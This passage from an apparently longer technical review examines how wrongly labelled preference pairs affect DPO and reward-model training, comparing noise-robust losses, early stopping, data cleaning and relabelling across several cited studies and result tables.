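| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

When labels were flipped based on response length, Dr. DPO did much better than plain DPO with 10% of labels flipped, but worse at 20% and above, where Dr. DPO ranked most test pairs wrongly. A likely reason is that once a model has learned to prefer short responses, correctly labelled pairs in which the longer response was preferred look like mistakes, and Dr. DPO gives them less weight. Plain DPO did worse with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%, so individual figures could be off by a few points.

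The results for random flips are more direct evidence on whether fitting wrong labels is harmful. Dr. DPO scored 2.9 points higher than plain DPO with no added flips and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher with them. The lead did not tend to grow as the researchers flipped more labels, though it should have if it came from fitting fewer wrong labels. Errors already in HH-RLHF may explain part of the initial lead, but some of it probably has nothing to do with wrong labels.

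The same pattern holds for the researchers' own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins shrink most when the model's parameters change slightly in an unfavourable direction. It beat DPO by 3.5 points with no added flips and by 2.0 to 4.3 points with random flips. In a separate check with 20% random flips, the method gave flipped pairs only 16.9% less weight than the others by the end of the first pass, so it did little to stop the model from learning them.

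### Ignoring doubtful labels or reversing them

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) tested cDPO without adding label noise. They trained three models for one pass on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set with labels from GPT-4, and compared them with DPO-trained models on seven sets of prompts. cDPO lost 18 of the 21 comparisons, with an average win rate of 46%. One pass gives a model little chance to memorize labels, so cDPO may have weakened the learning of correct labels without preventing much harm. They also tested a method they call rDPO, but they cite a paper on length bias as its source, so it may not be the loss described above.

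Their own method, PLC-DPO, sorts the pairs by margin during training. If a pair's margin is well above the recent average, the label is probably right. If it is well below, the label is probably flipped, and if it is close to the average, neither response may be clearly better. The method then trains the model towards the label, against it, or towards a margin of zero, in proportion to the evidence for each. Training starts with plain DPO so that the model can learn a general rule before the method starts sorting pairs.

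The researchers removed parts of PLC-DPO to see which mattered. On four sets of prompts, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with plain DPO on average. A version that only reduced the weight of doubtful pairs won 53.4%, and a version that never reversed a label won 51.6%. Most of the gain therefore depended on reversing labels. Reducing a pair's weight makes the model less likely to fit a wrong label, while reversing the label also teaches it to prefer the other response. PLC-DPO replaces labels using the model's own general rule, without outside knowledge.

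The gain grew as the researchers flipped more labels in two other data sets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. With no added flips, the method's win rate against DPO trained on the same data was about 50% on both. It rose to 57% on Nectar and 61% on ORPO-mix with 20% of labels flipped, and to 72% and 70% with 30% flipped. This growth is much better evidence that the method undoes harm from wrong labels than a constant lead would be.

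It still doesn't show how much of that harm came from fitting the noisy labels exactly. When 30 of every 100 labels are flipped, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 40. Reversing half of the wrong labels, and no correct ones, would raise that margin to 70, which would help even a model that memorized nothing.

The sorting was also far from accurate. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight for reversal was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. Because the unflipped pairs were four times as common, they received more of the total weight for reversal, although the method then reduces the influence of uncertain corrections.

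### Stopping DPO early

Early stopping keeps the same labels and the same loss, so it seems a purer test of whether preventing the fit helps. In theorems such as those of Wen and colleagues, it removes the lasting error that random label flips cause. In practice, developers usually stop training when loss on held-out pairs is lowest.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that stopping DPO training at the lowest held-out loss is too early. They trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured at each stage how often their answers beat those of the original model. This win rate kept rising after the held-out loss had passed its lowest point, but fell considerably when training ran for too many passes over the data. The best model came somewhere between the lowest loss and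 the end of training.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from the model growing more confident. As with reward models, held-out loss can rise just because the margins have grown, so a rise doesn't show that the model has started to memorize wrong labels.

The later fall in win rate looks more like harm from overfitting, but Barla and colleagues added no label noise and didn't measure which labels the models had fitted. They attribute the fall to the data set's limited coverage. DPO can raise the probability of responses unlike any in the data set, and the labels provide little information about how good those responses are. A model could get worse in this way even if every label were correct.

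The quality of the responses is another possible cause. In the *PLC-DPO* experiments on HH-RLHF, every method eventually made the model worse. Boryeong Cho and colleagues attribute this to training responses that were worse than those the model could already write. A correct label on such a pair only identifies the better of two poor answers, and continued training can still pull the model towards that poor answer.

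Barla and colleagues' remedy would also protect against memorized labels. They split the data into two or three parts, train a separate low-rank update on each, and favour responses to which all the resulting models assign a reasonably high probability. With this method, the win rate levelled off instead of falling. Each pair trains only one model, so a wrong label memorized by that model would have little effect on the combined answer. But an error shared across a whole topic would appear in every part of the data, so the method wouldn't remove it. The experiment doesn't show whether the method worked by limiting the effect of memorized labels or, as the researchers argue, by making the models more cautious about unfamiliar responses.

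They also argue that early stopping is not a real option, because developers can't monitor the quality of answers during training. That seems too strong, since the researchers did measure win rates at several stages. This takes more work than computing a loss, but a developer could measure win rates on a few hundred prompts and choose the best stage. The developer still couldn't tell from the improvement how much harm the wrong labels caused.

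### Cleaning with and without outside knowledge

Cleaning methods remove suspicious pairs or reverse their labels before training. The filter that helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments used the gold model that had defined the correct labels, which no developer has. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 more practical methods on four data sets. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned data set, first on the preferred responses and then with DPO, and had a separate reward model score its answers. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods:

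| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six outside models disagree with the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label in the same cases | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if models trained on the same data disagree most | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
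| Keep a varied set of prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

The method in the fifth row comes closest to preventing the fit without adding information. Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on the data set itself, averaged their margins for each pair, and removed the pairs with the lowest averages. The gains were small, and on UltraFeedback the score fell. These figures are the best results from removing 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. Averaged over all four proportions, this kind of cleaning lowered the score on every data set except HH-RLHF.

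Six outside reward models did much better. They had been trained on other preference data, so the filter could use information that wasn't in the labels. The filter may also have been more accurate because a reward model trained on the noisy data can fit some of the wrong labels, which makes those pairs look correct. The outside models may also share some biases with the reward model that scored the answers, which would exaggerate their advantage.

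A second measure shows a smaller difference. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on uncleaned data. For the two removal methods, with the outside models first, it judged the answers at least as good 71% and 68% of the time on HH-RLHF, 65% and 68% on UltraFeedback, 77% and 67% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 75% and 64% on HelpSteer2. Ties count in a model's favour, so a rate above 50% doesn't by itself show an improvement.

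The last row is the strongest reason to doubt that handling wrong labels explains all the gains. This method keeps 6,000 prompts on a wide range of subjects without using the preference labels, yet it raised the score on three of the four data sets. Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that a majority of outside models had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Removing such a pair can help even if its label is correct, but reversing the label can't fix the prompt.

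Wrong labels alone don't easily explain the PKU-SafeRLHF results. Removing only the pairs that all six models reject cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair that most of the models reject, which includes those same pairs, raised it to 8.48. The scores may therefore vary a lot from one training run to the next. Removing pairs also changes which unsafe answers the model learns to imitate in the supervised stage, because most preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe by GPT-4o-mini's standard.

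Yeh and Li also combined cleaning with rDPO. Without cleaning, rDPO scored lower than plain DPO on all four data sets. Removing the pairs that most outside models rejected raised rDPO's score on all four. The gain was about as large as plain DPO's on three data sets and half as large on PKU-SafeRLHF. If rDPO had already cancelled the effect of the wrong labels, cleaning should have helped it less. Either the errors weren't random enough for rDPO to cancel, or much of the benefit of cleaning comes from something other than removing wrong labels.

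### A few clean labels and safer models

Pan and colleagues tested whether better reward models lead to safer language models. They kept clean labels for 5% of the PKU-SafeRLHF training data and corrupted the rest. Their method, CleanRM, uses the clean examples to estimate a flip rate for every other response, then applies the corrected loss. The researchers used the resulting reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning, and measured safety on HarmBench (harmful requests), FFT (prompts that test for false, unfair or toxic answers) and DAN (jailbreak prompts that people have shared online). Higher scores are safer:

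| Reward model | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | Llama-3.1-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| Best without clean labels | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

These are large gains on tests of safety itself. The best method without clean labels achieved between 43% and 79% of CleanRM's improvement, so much of the harm was avoidable without any new correct information. The clean labels probably account for part of the remainder, but they are not enough by themselves, since FasTEN, an older method that also uses them, scored lower on all six tests than the best method without them. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it doesn't show how much those labels contribute on their own.

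Pan and colleagues say that training directly on noisy feedback makes a reward model memorize the noise, but they don't report how many wrong labels the uncorrected model fitted. They also stopped training it when its validation results stopped improving, so it may not have fitted all the wrong labels. The gains therefore measure the harm from noisy labels in a model that already had some protection against overfitting. The safety scores also don't show whether the models began to refuse more harmless requests.

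### Relabelling borderline prompts

Relabelling is the most direct way to add correct information. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students relabel 1,275 borderline prompts from WildGuardMix, a data set for training classifiers that detect harmful requests. An earlier set of classifiers had given these prompts a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the prompts.

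The researchers then trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels. A larger model wrote a justification for every label, and the classifier learned to produce both the label and the justification. With the new labels, its average F1 on held-out data rose from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

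That is a small gain for changing more than a quarter of the labels, and it could be partly chance. For another classifier in the same study, the 95% confidence interval around an F1 of 0.818 ran from 0.807 to 0.830. The new labels also contained errors. When two students labelled the same prompt, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect. If harmful and safe prompts were about equally common, the students disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts. If all the errors were also independent, about 13% of the new labels would be wrong, compared with 20% of the originals, so relabelling would have removed only about a third of the errors.

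The classifiers trained for at most five passes and stopped when validation results got worse, so they had limited chance to memorize the original mistakes. The gain more likely came from learning a better rule for borderline prompts than from avoiding an exact fit. The students had also written a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve. When the classifier also learned to produce these descriptions, F1 rose another 0.011, to 0.822, with no further change to the labels.
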